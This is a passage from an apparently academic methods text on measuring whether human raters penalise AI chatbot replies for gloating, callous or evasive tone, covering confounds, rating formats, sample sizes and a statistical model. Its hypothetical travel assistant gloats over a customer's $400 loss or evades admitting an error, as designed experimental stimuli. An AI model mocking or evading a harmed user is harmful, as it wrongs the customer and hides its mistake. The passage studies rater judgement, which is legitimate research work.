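Retirement might make no difference, since the participants in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* ignored an offender's chance of reoffending. But Darley et al. report one exception. When a brain tumour had caused a man's violence, people did want to lock him up to prevent further harm. It is unclear whether raters would see a gloating chatbot as a wicked person or, more like the man with the tumour, as a danger to be contained. If they see it as a danger, expected harm will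 account for more of the gap than the studies of ordinary criminals suggest. The evidence from those studies is also limited, since the first of the two experiments had only 54 participants, all university students.

Even if the assistant has been deleted, raters may worry about other chatbots, because people generalise from one AI system to the rest. After the rating, the experimenter should therefore ask how likely the company's other assistants are to mislead customers. If raters who saw the gleeful reply still think this is more likely than other raters do in the retired condition, part of the gap in ratings reflects expected harm.

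### Counting the insult to the customer

The private note described earlier hides the remark from the customer, but people may judge a note in a log differently from a message. A closer comparison keeps the reply the same and varies only whether it arrives. In one version of the record, the customer reads it on 12 March. In the other, a mail server fault destroys it, and she follows the refund steps on the airline's website the same day. If the rating gap is just as wide when the reply is not delivered, her hurt feelings cannot be the cause.

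The undelivered reply was also no use to her, which will probably lower the ratings of both versions. That shouldn't change the gap much unless ratings get close to the bottom of the scale. If the neutral reply drops to 2.0 on a scale that starts at 1, the gleeful reply can be at most one point lower, so the gap may shrink only because the scale has no more room. The same problem can arise whenever a change of circumstances gives the neutral reply a low rating.

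If the gap shrinks, the insult may be the reason, but raters may also care less about glee that nobody saw, just as people may forgive a cruel email that its writer never managed to send. Using both the private note and the undelivered reply helps because they have different weaknesses.

Who receives the insult also matters. Crockett and colleagues had punishers respond to trustees who had cheated either them or somebody else. Punishers secretly punished in both cases, but spent more when they were the victims (*d* = 0.52 for trustees who had chosen to return nothing). Paid raters who read about a stranded customer are bystanders. A user who clicks thumbs-down on a reply that mocked her is the victim, so her penalty could be larger than any found in an experiment with paid raters.

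### Finding the reply less useful

All the matched replies contain the same refund steps, and according to the record, the customer used them successfully. Raters may still feel the gleeful reply does its job less well, perhaps because they expect an upset reader to miss the deadline or think good service includes tact.

To test this, the experimenter can make the refund steps unnecessary. In this variant, the airline refunds $120 automatically on 11 March, and the customer writes only to ask whether the assistant accepts that its advice was wrong. Her loss is still $400, and the neutral, callous, gleeful and defiant replies all answer her question in the same words. If raters marked the gleeful reply down in the original version because it made the steps harder to use, they now have much less reason to do so.

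The evasive reply fails this test by design, because it doesn't answer the customer's only question. For that signal, the experimenter could have the airline confirm in writing that the assistant was wrong, so the customer needs nothing from the reply.

A rater who dislikes the assistant may call its reply useless for that reason. If so, the simpler method of asking raters how useful each reply was and adjusting for their answers would remove part of the vice penalty along with the effect of real differences in usefulness.

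### Teaching the system manners

If a rater marks the gleeful reply down to make the next version politer, that part of the gap is not part of the vice penalty, whether or not such marks actually improve the system. Research on human punishment suggests that people have a strong wish to teach wrongdoers, which combines wanting them to behave better with wanting them to understand that they did wrong.

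The best evidence comes from *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* (Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein, 2020), an experiment with 1,959 recruits that paired people online to share 50 small tasks for equal pay. One partner divided the work, but the researchers allowed only unfair divisions, which left the other partner with 40 or 45 tasks. The overworked partner didn't know about this restriction. Both then received a surprise bonus of $1, and the overworked partner could cut the other's bonus by 50 cents, by 90 cents or not at all, at no cost to themselves. The 90-cent cut always stayed secret, but the 50-cent cut came with one of four messages. The table shows the choices of the 805 overworked partners in the analysis, as percentages calculated from the paper's regression results.

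| Message with the 50-cent cut | No cut | 50 cents | 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Your bonus was reduced | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| It was reduced because you were unfair | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 32% | 34% | 34% |

A wish to make the unfair partner suffer more cannot explain why people chose to give a reason for the cut. They expected a plain notice of the cut to make the partner feel bad, but offering that option had no reliable effect on their choices. Adding the reason did have an effect. Most of the people it attracted would otherwise have chosen the harsher, secret cut, so they accepted a lighter punishment to be able to explain it. They did not expect the explanation to hurt more than the plain notice.

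Molnar and colleagues also asked whether each option would make the partner treat others better in future. Controlling for the answers reduced the effect of the explanation by only about 17%, so most people who wanted to explain themselves were apparently not trying to improve the partner's behavior. But a single question measures that motive only roughly, and its true share of the effect could be larger.

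This result is often hard to reconcile with the secret punishments in Crockett and colleagues' game, which they took as proof of retribution. The two groups disagree mainly about what "retribution" means. For Molnar and colleagues, it means making someone suffer, and a person who never learns of a cut does not suffer from it. They therefore classify secret cuts as *distributive justice*, the wish to restore a fair division of money. Yet 63% of the people in their no-message condition cut the bonus secretly. The definition used here requires desert but not suffering, so many of those people might count as retributive. Others may only have wanted fair pay for the extra work. Crockett and colleagues could separate retribution from concern for fairness by comparing the trustee's own decisions with the computer's, for which the trustee deserved no blame.

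Petersen et al. (2012) offer an evolutionary reason for wanting to teach, which is that punishment works by making an exploiter give more weight to other people's welfare. A callous reply looks like a clear case of giving that welfare no weight, so callousness may provoke the urge to correct more than the other signals do. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people use rewards and punishments to convey what they want, and expect the learner to work out what they mean. A rater who thinks this way might give the gleeful reply a 1 to make her objection clear, even if she thinks it deserves a 3.

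The experimenter can test for all of this by withholding some ratings from training. Before raters score a reply, a computer decides at random, with even odds, whether their rating will go to developers for training or to a research file that no developer will see, and the instructions tell raters which. The instructions are then true, and because the choice is random, raters have no reason to think that the researchers discard ratings of unimportant replies. The instructions should also say that the training ratings will shape the company's future assistants. Otherwise the comparison makes no sense for a retired assistant, which nobody can train.

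Discarding the rating might lead some raters to score a rude reply lower, because they cannot use it to send a message. In Molnar and colleagues' experiment, people chose the harsh cut more often when they had no way to explain themselves. Crockett and colleagues found that people punished less when the punishment was secret, so discarding the rating is still more likely to shrink the gap overall. But if the two tendencies cancelled out, the gap would stay the same even though raters cared about teaching.

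A second test avoids this problem. Every rater gets a box next to the score for comments on the assistant's manners. Half are told that developers will read the comments, and half that nobody will. If raters have been using the score to complain about manners, those who expect developers to read their comments should deduct less for the gleeful remark, just as people in the experiment stopped making the harsher cut once they could explain.

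### If raters do not believe the instructions

The results of all these comparisons are still open to doubt, because raters may not believe that an assistant is gone or that nobody will use a rating. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, asked participants afterwards whether their choices had really affected other people's money. The games were real, but 38% of participants did not believe it. Claessens and colleagues argue that this matters little for their results, because people tend to behave similarly in real and hypothetical games. That defence does not help here, because the experimenter varies what raters are told about consequences, and the test depends on raters believing it.

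People can also believe an instruction without applying it. Asking respondents to think in the abstract made no difference in Dafoe and colleagues' survey. Carlsmith and colleagues mention research in which death penalty supporters gave deterrence as their reason but kept their opinion when shown evidence that the penalty does not deter. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found that people in nationally representative samples supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences. Raters might likewise agree that a discarded rating can't teach anybody anything but mark the gleeful reply down just as much.

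Some precautions are easy to add. Crockett and colleagues made punishers pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment before they played, and the rating study can use a similar quiz. After the rating, raters can say how likely they think it is that developers will use their score. The experimenter shouldn't simply drop those who disbelieve the instruction, because trusting and suspicious raters may also react differently to glee.

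She can instead keep everyone and correct for weak belief with a method that Dafoe and colleagues describe, which divides the effect of an instruction by its effect on the belief it targets. Suppose that the instruction lowers the share of raters who think their score will be used from 90% to 40%, and shrinks the gap by 0.2 points (invented figures). The estimate for raters whose minds it changed is

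0.2 / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4 points

This works only if the instruction affects ratings through that belief alone. It might also make raters careless, since they have little reason to think carefully about scores that nobody will use. Careless raters would give the two replies more similar scores. The experimenter can check for carelessness by comparing how well each group remembers the reply.

It also helps to include a reply whose only fault is that it could harm later customers. A polite version could give the deadline for claims as 30 April instead of 31 March. This customer claimed on 12 March, so the mistake didn't affect her, but it could make later customers miss their refunds. If raters forgive the mistake more readily when the assistant is retired, they have understood that it is retired and taken that into account. It would then be hard to explain by inattention if the rating gap for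 the gleeful reply were as wide for a retired assistant as for one still in use. If raters don't forgive the mistake more readily, the result is ambiguous, because they may dislike inaccuracy whether or not it can do harm.

Raters might also guess the purpose of the study and try to help. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, by Mummolo and Peterson, offers some reassurance. They told some participants what the researchers hoped to find, and this did not change the effects across five experimental designs and more than 12,000 participants. Those were political surveys, and a question about one's own kindness to chatbots may be no more sensitive than political questions.

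None of these precautions rules out habit. A rebuke usually has an audience and often has an effect, so people may rebuke automatically in the rare case where it has neither. Claessens and colleagues similarly suggest that people may avoid punishing for fear of retaliation even where retaliation is impossible. Raters who still deduct marks despite every instruction could therefore be acting on a habit they learned because low marks usually do some good. They would be reacting to the vice with no consequence in mind, which fits the definition of a vice penalty, but consequences would still explain why they have the habit.

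### Raters with different motives

An average gap can also hide raters who behave in opposite ways. Claessens and colleagues had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six short games in which another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing. Participants could then pay 10 pence to reduce that player's money. The games differed in who was richer, who lost the money, whether a computer made the decision and how much damage a cut did. Each possible motive for punishing predicted a different pattern across the twelve decisions. For example, someone seeking revenge would punish anyone who stole from them but nobody who stole from a third person.

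About 43% of participants never punished. Another 13% followed one of two patterns aimed at reducing inequality. Only about 2% matched the patterns for deterring thieves or enforcing a norm, and 11 people matched the pattern for revenge. Around two-fifths fitted no pattern exactly, so these shares understate how common each motive is.

Most of this does not carry over to ratings, but the method does. A chatbot has no money, so raters cannot use a low mark to make anyone's earnings more equal. Raters also pay nothing to give a low mark, whereas players in the games had to pay to punish, and 72% of those who never punished agreed that they would have cut someone's money if it had cost them nothing. To apply the method, each rater has to score replies in several conditions. A rater who marks the gleeful reply down only when the assistant is still in use behaves like someone guarding against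 harm, while one who does so in every condition is more likely to be applying a vice penalty.

Asking raters for their reasons may help a little. In Claessens and colleagues' study, people who followed the norm-enforcing pattern tended to describe their motive correctly, but those who followed the deterrent pattern did not. Crockett and colleagues had found the reverse for deterrence.

### What to call the remaining difference

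Crossing all five factors with two replies would take 64 combinations, too many for most budgets. A smaller design has seven cases: the ordinary one, five that each change one factor, and one that changes all five. With two replies, that makes 14 combinations. When all five change, raters record the harm before they see the reply, the assistant no longer exists, the reply never arrived, the customer already had her refund, and no developer will see the score. The rating gap between the two replies in this case is the *remaining difference*.

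The experimenter should take it directly from that last case, because subtracting the five separate reductions from the original 1.5 points would count some reasons twice. For instance, a rater who worries about future customers may worry less both when the company retires the assistant and when the researchers discard her score, so two of the reductions would include the same worry.

The five rival explanations do not account for the remaining difference, but raters may simply dislike the words, just as someone may wince at a parrot's swearing without thinking badly of the parrot. One more comparison tests this by stating in the record that a software fault pasted the last sentence into the reply from a film script. The words are the same, but they are no longer evidence of what the assistant enjoys. If the gleeful sentence lowers the rating by 0.3 points when it comes from the script and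 by 0.8 when it comes from the assistant, the other 0.5 points depend on raters attributing the sentence to the assistant (these figures are also invented).

We can reasonably call those 0.5 points an estimate of the vice penalty if raters also say the assistant seems gleeful in one case and not in the other. The estimate may be low, because raters may also deduct points for the pasted line of film dialogue, which is itself a fault. It may be high if some raters never believed the assistant was gone. It also applies only to this signal, scenario and group of raters, and to an odd situation in which a rating has no purpose. In ordinary work, raters know their scores matter, and the vice penalty could be larger or smaller.

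Mere distaste for glee would also produce this estimate, so it still doesn't measure retribution. To separate the two, the experimenter would need to vary how much further punishment the assistant deserves while keeping its gleeful remark the same, perhaps by stating that the company had already penalised it heavily for that remark. Raters who want the assistant to get what it deserves should then deduct less, but those who merely dislike the glee should not. The lower rating is also not necessarily a mistake, because a company may want its raters to object to gloating even when it does no further harm.

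## Choosing raters, rating formats and sample size

The scores in all of these comparisons depend partly on who gives them, what the experimenter asks and how many replies each rater sees. The experimenter also has to decide how many raters and scenarios to use. Having too few scenarios is harder to fix than having too few raters, because extra raters can't make up for missing scenarios.

### Four ways of asking

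| Format | Question in the travel case | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | How good is this reply, from 1 to 7? | The total cue effect |
| Separate scores | How much harm did the assistant do? How good was its manner? | Whether dislike of the manner affects judgements of harm |
| A choice | Which of these two replies is better? | How many raters prefer the neutral reply |
| A forced trade-off | Which assistant did worse, the gleeful one whose customer lost $400 or the neutral one whose customer lost $1,000? | The harm equivalent |

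Raters should give the *overall score* first, on a separate page. If they see a question about manner, they will infer that manner matters, and they can record their disapproval there instead, as with the comment box described earlier. *Separate scores* are useful afterwards. If the gleeful reply gets a worse score for harm, raters may be counting the insult as harm, or their dislike of the assistant may have affected how they see the $400 loss, so the question should define harm. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning with perfect consistency.

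Most developers train on a *choice* between replies, which records which reply each rater prefers but not how strongly. If every rater thinks the neutral reply is better by a tenth of a point, all of them will choose it, and under the reward-model formula given earlier, no finite gap between two scores predicts a unanimous choice. If one rater in ten would deduct five points from the other reply and the rest have no preference, the neutral reply will win only about 55% of the time.

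Raters comparing matched outputs also need an "about the same" option. A rater who cares only about the recorded harm has no reason to prefer either reply, and if the scale has no midpoint, even a slight distaste for one of them will decide her answer. Some developers deliberately leave ties out, but in *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback, Lambert describes a five-point scale that allows them and notes that this choice changes the data.

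For the *forced trade-off*, the experimenter fixes the loss of the gleeful assistant's customer at $400 and randomly varies the other customer's loss, say from $500 to $5,000. The harm equivalent is the extra loss at which raters split evenly between the two assistants. The question has to cover everything each assistant did, including its wrong visa advice, so that raters take the loss into account.

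She could instead ask each rater to name the loss that would make the two assistants equally bad, which is called *matching*. Raters' answers may differ from those they would give if they chose between the assistants. In *Moral preference reversals* (2024), Landy, Lemli and colleagues compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one indirectly to save a few. People judged the direct killing morally better more often in matching than when they chose between the two or rated them. If matching makes people give more weight to numbers, it will produce a smaller harm equivalent, so experimenters should report the method with the figure.

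### Seeing one reply or two

Which of two options people rate higher can depend on whether each person sees both or only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call the first *joint evaluation* and the second *separate evaluation*. In one experiment they review, people said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more ($33,200 against $31,200). Among people who saw only one, those who saw the candidate with better grades offered more ($32,700 against $26,800).

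Hsee and colleagues explain this with the *evaluability hypothesis*. Participants knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but they couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. Features that are hard to judge without a comparison therefore count for more in joint evaluation.

A $400 loss is probably one of those features. Few raters know how it compares with the harm from other chatbot mistakes, but anyone can see that gloating is nasty. Raters who see a single reply may therefore give the glee much more weight than the loss, which would make the harm equivalent very large. Stating the usual range of losses can help them, but the range itself affects the answer. Hsee and colleagues argue that test scores of 590 and 610 will seem further apart to people who think scores run from 550 to 650 than to those who think they run from 400 to 800. Stating a narrow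 range of losses would likewise make each extra dollar affect ratings more and reduce the harm equivalent. The range should come from real complaints if possible.

Moral judgements can reverse in the same way when people compare two cases instead of reading only one. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, described a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill or sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised it to $15. People who read only one version rated the direct increase as more unethical than the sale (6.85 against 5.05 on a ten-point scale). People who compared the two thought the sale was worse, by an average of 0.94 on a scale from −5 to 5. The result was similar for a property developer who either cleaned up part of a toxic site or sold it to someone who cleaned up none of it.

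In both cases, people judged the more harmful option to be worse only when they evaluated the two options together. Raters might therefore give the gleeful reply a very low score when they see it alone, but prefer it in a forced trade-off because its customer lost less. This is only an analogy, since the companies differed in how directly they acted, not in how they spoke about it.

Those studies varied two features at once. Matched outputs vary only one, so this kind of reversal can't occur, but the size of the effect may still differ between joint and separate evaluation. Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, argue that the difference depends on how easily people can judge the feature alone and on whether they think it should influence their decision. How many programs a candidate has written is hard to judge alone but clearly relevant, so it has more effect in joint evaluation.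 Whether a candidate belongs to a minority that suffers discrimination is easy to notice, but people think they should ignore it, so it has more effect in separate evaluation.

Showing raters both replies should therefore affect each signal differently. Glee is obvious even in a single reply. If raters are asked only about harm, those who see both replies may notice that the facts are identical and decide that the scores should be too, so the effect of glee should shrink. Raters can easily miss evasiveness in a single reply, as the study of vague refusals suggested, but they should notice it next to a reply that admits the mistake. Most people would also consider evasiveness a fair reason for a lower score, so its effect should grow. Coldness may also lower scores more when raters can compare the reply with a warmer one. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on AI outputs.

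Seeing both replies also shows raters what the experiment is testing, because only one sentence in five differs. Some raters will then apply a rule they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, such as taking two points off for rudeness. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the research doesn't settle whether either kind of evaluation is reliable. It makes sense to choose the format that matches the setting being studied. Users who click thumbs-down have usually seen one reply, while paid annotators have often seen two.

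Separate evaluation is better for the main test because it hides the manipulation. A second group of raters can then choose between pairs, which shows whether the result applies to the format developers train on. Scoring several replies in a row falls between these two formats. Hsee and colleagues note that people may compare a later option with one they remember, so only each rater's first score is purely separate. Nobody should see two versions of the same scenario in the main test.

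### Lay raters and trained annotators

Lay participants are cheap to recruit online, and their reactions resemble those of ordinary users. But the ratings that shape commercial systems often come from annotators who work from written instructions. If those instructions require lower scores for disrespectful replies, a low score for the gleeful reply may show only that the annotator followed the instructions.

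Such instructions can change the result for evasiveness in particular. In Anthropic's early work with human feedback, crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers to harmful requests, and the models trained on their feedback were often evasive. In later work, also from 2022, the company told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. An annotator given this instruction might rate the travel assistant's evasive reply lower without thinking any worse of the assistant.

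According to Lambert, companies and their data suppliers now agree on detailed instructions for every annotation task, but outsiders normally don't see them. In 2022, OpenAI released the full instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human rankings. They contain pages of guidance on ranking replies as helpful, truthful and harmless. The document later disappeared from public view, but Lambert recovered a copy. Since 2024, OpenAI has also published a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave but is not a rating guideline. Lambert notes that outsiders cannot check how the data connects the two. He considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples of preference data with a documented collection process.

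The experimenter can test the effect of guidelines by writing her own and assigning them to raters at random. One group gets no guideline, a second reads "Judge only whether the information is correct and complete", and a third reads "Mark down replies that treat the customer with disrespect". If the gap between the neutral and gleeful replies persists in the second group, raters are penalising the remark even though they were told to judge only the information. If the gap appears only in the third group, the guideline probably caused it.

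The evasive reply needs a different test, because it really is less complete.

She should run these conditions with both lay raters and trained annotators. She can't randomly assign experience, so any difference between the groups might be due to age, country or pay. But experience could also matter, because someone who has read thousands of chatbot replies knows how they usually sound and can judge a cold reply without seeing a warm one next to it.

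Raters' working conditions might also affect their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer soothing replies, which offer immediate sympathy and validation and are slow to move on to anything else. If so, tired or distressed raters might penalise callousness more than rested ones do.

The evidence for this is indirect, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. They cite reports of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, who may work for the same suppliers as preference raters, but they have no direct evidence that strain changes preference ratings. Their calculations use illustrative numbers. For example, if strain affects 20% of choices and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the soothing reply in those cases, the overall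 share choosing it rises by three points. Testing their central prediction, that the preference for soothing replies grows as raters see more distressing material, would require companies' private records.

They also worry that raters who share an employer and working conditions will give similar answers. They calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 could provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters if answers within each group correlate at 0.1. This is less of a problem for an experiment that randomly assigns versions within each group, because a group's strictness or exhaustion will affect its scores for both versions. The gap between the versions could still vary from group to group. The experimenter should record how long each annotator had been working and what they had just been rating.

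### Raters who contradict themselves

Excluding inconsistent raters requires caution, because doing so changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were judging how harmful users' requests were, not AI replies, but the same thing could happen in a study of replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent raters therefore raises the average score as well as reducing noise.

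They take this to mean that inconsistency makes people more lenient. The pattern might also reflect how people use the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent. It is still unclear whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

Some of the contradictions were large. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to an identical exchange in which a user said "Hello" and the model greeted them. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, a rater's scores for them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and the researchers themselves decided which requests were equivalent.

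An experimenter can measure inconsistency by having each rater score two ordinary replies twice, once early in the session and once near the end. The repeats should not contain a character signal, because gloating may be less shocking the second time. Their main use is to show how noisy the scores are. If *r* is the correlation between the first and second scores, noise reduces a true standardised effect *d* to roughly

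observed *d* = true *d* × √r

With a correlation of 0.7, a true effect of 0.50 will look like one of 0.42.

The main analysis should keep inconsistent raters. A second analysis can leave them out, using a cut-off chosen before data collection. If the results differ on whether raters mark outputs down for glee, readers need to see both. The repeats will not detect raters who consistently treat an insult as harm, so the instructions still need to define harm.

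### How many raters

Suppose that each rater scores one reply, and half see the gleeful version. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of raters per version is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations.

| True effect (*d*) | Raters per version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
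| 0.50 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.35 | 128 | 256 |
| 0.30 | 175 | 350 |

The first two effect sizes come from judgements of character and of the act in the study of the man who beat a cat. Planning around 0.50 would be risky because raters score replies rather than character, and the penalty for a machine is probably smaller than for a person. Noise also increases the number of raters needed. If it shrinks the measured effect from 0.50 to 0.42, the study needs about 90 raters per version instead of 63.

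The comparisons that separate rival explanations need many more people. The previous section imagined a gap of 1.5 points for an assistant in use and 0.9 points for a retired one. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the first gap is a full standard deviation, and about 32 raters are enough to detect it. The 0.6-point change in the gap is only 0.4 standard deviations, and it depends on four averages, each with its own error. The formula then becomes

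n per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

which gives about 196 raters in each of four groups, or 785 in total. The comparison with the film script, where the imagined difference was 0.5 points, would take about 1,130 raters. An experimenter who plans only for the total cue effect will probably find it, but will not be able to say what caused it.

### How many scenarios

All these figures assume that only the travel scenario matters. Most people would want to draw conclusions about callous or gleeful replies in general, which a single scenario can't support. People may, for example, be unusually sensitive about airlines. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that using one example leaves it unclear what the experiment has varied, which is the problem raised earlier for single sentences.

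Scenarios are a sample, just as raters are. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that researchers who ignore this will too often report effects that disappear with new materials. They also show that with a fixed number of scenarios, adding raters increases a study's power only up to a limit, which may be far below 100%.

The reason is easy to see in the standard error, which measures how far the estimated effect is likely to be from the true average. With both versions of every scenario in the study and one reply per rater, it is

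SE = √( τ²/q + 2σ²/n )

Here *q* is the number of scenarios, *n* is the number of raters per version across all scenarios, σ is the standard deviation of scores within a scenario, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across scenarios. Adding raters reduces only the second term.

Suppose that glee lowers ratings by 0.5 points on average, τ is 0.5 and σ is 1.5. With four scenarios, the standard error is 0.33 for 100 raters per version and 0.26 for 1,000, and no number of raters can bring it below 0.25. With 16 scenarios and 100 raters per version, it is slightly below 0.25. The next table gives the highest power possible with any number of raters under these assumptions.

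| Scenarios | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 4 | 29% |
| 8 | 68% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 99% |

If the effect varied half as much between scenarios, four scenarios could give about 75% power. Nobody knows how much the effect of character signals in AI outputs varies between scenarios (τ), so an early study should use at least 20 scenarios and estimate it. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting small effects required more than 100 items.

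With matched outputs, every scenario appears in both a gleeful and a neutral version, so a scenario that annoys everyone lowers both averages without changing the difference between them. If the gleeful and neutral replies came from different scenarios, ordinary differences between scenarios would add to the error. Judd and colleagues therefore recommend using every item in both conditions whenever possible.

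To limit fatigue, the experimenter can give each rater a random five of the 20 scenarios, with one version of each. Judd and colleagues similarly suggest dividing participants into groups that each respond to a different set of items. The pilot is a bigger expense, because under the strict test of equal harm described earlier, 20 scenarios with two versions each and 155 raters per version would need 6,200 ratings, or 1,240 people reading five scenarios each.

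The usual advice is to choose representative scenarios, so that the results apply to scenarios nobody tested. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues instead that the main aim should be to rule out other explanations for the effect. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis say that researchers usually choose materials unsystematically and then average over them, which hides any flaws. They propose dividing the possible materials into categories and sampling from each using a procedure that others can repeat.

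For AI replies, the categories might be the kind of loss (money, time or missed opportunities) and the kind of service. The experimenter would list possible incidents in each combination, draw some at random and only then write the replies. This prevents her from picking the incidents in which gloating sounds worst. The procedure serves both aims reasonably well if the list is broad. Anyone repeating the study should draw new scenarios, and often more of them, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends. Reusing the original scenarios would also reproduce any effects peculiar to them.

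### What to preregister

An experiment with four formats, two kinds of rater and several signals offers many chances to find a positive result by luck. The experimenter should therefore *preregister* it, which means publishing a dated plan before she collects any data. The plan should state:

- which signal, format and group of raters provide the main test, and whether those raters see one reply or two
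- the exact wording of the questions, guidelines and incident records
- the smallest effect worth detecting, the number of raters and scenarios, and the values of σ and τ behind those numbers
- how she drew the scenarios, the pilot's pass marks, and what happens when a scenario fails
- which comparisons test each rival explanation, and how much the gap must shrink to count in that explanation's favour
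- when data collection stops, and whether she will look at the results before then
- how she will treat raters who fail attention checks, contradict themselves or disbelieve the instructions
- the statistical model, and the adjustment for testing several signals
- how small the remaining difference must be before she concludes that any vice penalty is negligible

The last item needs its own sample-size calculation. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5-point penalty may still be too small to rule out one of 0.3 points.

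## Analysing the ratings, with a worked example

A preregistered plan has to name its statistical model, which is easiest to understand through a numerical example. The data set below is invented, as are all other figures not taken from a named study.

Suppose 400 raters each read five of 20 scenarios and score one reply in each, this time from 0 to 100. In every scenario, an assistant's mistake costs a customer money. Half of the raters learn that the assistant is still in use and that developers will train on their ratings. The other half learn that the company has retired the assistant and that the researchers will discard their ratings. The loss is $40, except that each rater in the in-use group also scores one neutral reply to a customer who lost $400.

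| Assistant and rating | Loss | Neutral reply | Gleeful reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use, rating used | $40 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| In use, rating used | $400 | 40 | not shown | |
| Retired, rating discarded | $40 | 59 | 54 | 5 |

For an assistant in use, the total cue effect is 60 − 48 = 12 points. Raising the loss from $40 to $400 lowers the neutral reply's rating by 20 points. Adding one gleeful sentence therefore lowers the rating 60% as much as making the loss ten times as large.

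### From points to dollars

To turn the 12 points into a harm equivalent, the experimenter has to assume something about ratings for losses between $40 and $400. Suppose that they fall in step with the logarithm of the loss. For a loss of L dollars, the neutral reply's expected rating is then

rating = 60 − 20 × log₁₀(L / 40)

Setting this equal to 48, the gleeful reply's average, gives

log₁₀(L / 40) = 12 / 20 = 0.6

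L = 40 × 10^0.6 ≈ 159

The gleeful reply scored 48 when the customer lost $40. A neutral reply would get the same score if the customer had lost about $159, so the harm equivalent of the gleeful remark is the extra loss, about $119.

The logarithmic scale assumes that multiplying the loss by a given factor always lowers the rating by the same number of points, so going from $40 to $400 lowers it as much as going from $400 to $4,000. That is plausible for money, but two losses aren't enough to confirm it. If every extra dollar lowered the rating equally, the harm equivalent would be $216, nearly twice the logarithmic estimate. Testing a third loss of about $126, halfway between the others on the logarithmic scale, would help to show which assumption is right. The neutral reply should average 50 there if the logarithmic scale is right, and about 55 if every dollar counts equally.

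On this scale, the dollar figure also depends on the starting loss. For a customer who had already lost $400, the same 12 points would equal about $1,190 in further losses. Whatever the starting loss, glee lowers the rating as much as making the loss about four times as large, so experimenters should report this ratio too.

A single figure makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If the 95% confidence interval for the cue effect runs from 8 to 16 points, the harm equivalent runs from about $60 to $212, and that range doesn't include any error in the 20-point effect of the loss.

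### The drop from 12 points to 5

The gap shrinks by 7 points when the assistant is retired and the rating discarded, so those 7 points depend on expected consequences. Raters may infer from the glee that the assistant will do more harm, and mark it down for that. Or they may expect the same harm from both assistants but mind the glee more in one that still deals with customers. This design can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show how much of the drop is due to retirement and how much to discarding the rating, because both changed together.

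The remaining 5 points are only an upper bound on the vice penalty. The insult to the customer and the other rival explanations could still account for some or all of them. If some raters do not believe that the assistant is gone, part of the 5 points also reflects the consequences they expect.

The upper bound holds only if nothing raises the gleeful reply's rating. If gloating made the assistant seem more competent, as visible pleasure did for avengers in one of the revenge experiments, a gain of 2 points could hide part of a 7-point vice penalty, leaving a difference of 5. The figure of 5 is also only an estimate, and if its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 8.7, a cautious experimenter would put the upper bound nearer 9.

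If a larger loss matters just as much to raters of a retired assistant, the 5 points are equivalent to an extra loss of about $31. The 7 points are equivalent to about $50. The two amounts don't add up to $119 because each point on this scale multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Any subtraction therefore has to be done in points before converting to dollars.

### The statistical model

The data set contains 2,000 ratings, but they come from only 400 people and 20 scenarios. Some raters are strict, and some incidents annoy everybody. A *mixed model* allows for both. For the rating y that rater i gives in scenario j, it is

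yᵢⱼ = (β₀ + u₀ᵢ + w₀ⱼ) + (β₁ + u₁ᵢ + w₁ⱼ)Gᵢⱼ + (β₂ + w₂ⱼ)Hᵢⱼ + (β₃ + w₃ⱼ)Rᵢ + (β₄ + w₄ⱼ)GᵢⱼRᵢ + εᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Gᵢⱼ | Whether the reply is gleeful | 1 or 0 |
| Hᵢⱼ | Whether the loss is $400 instead of $40 | 1 or 0 |
| Rᵢ | Whether the rater learns that the assistant is retired and the rating discarded | 1 or 0 |
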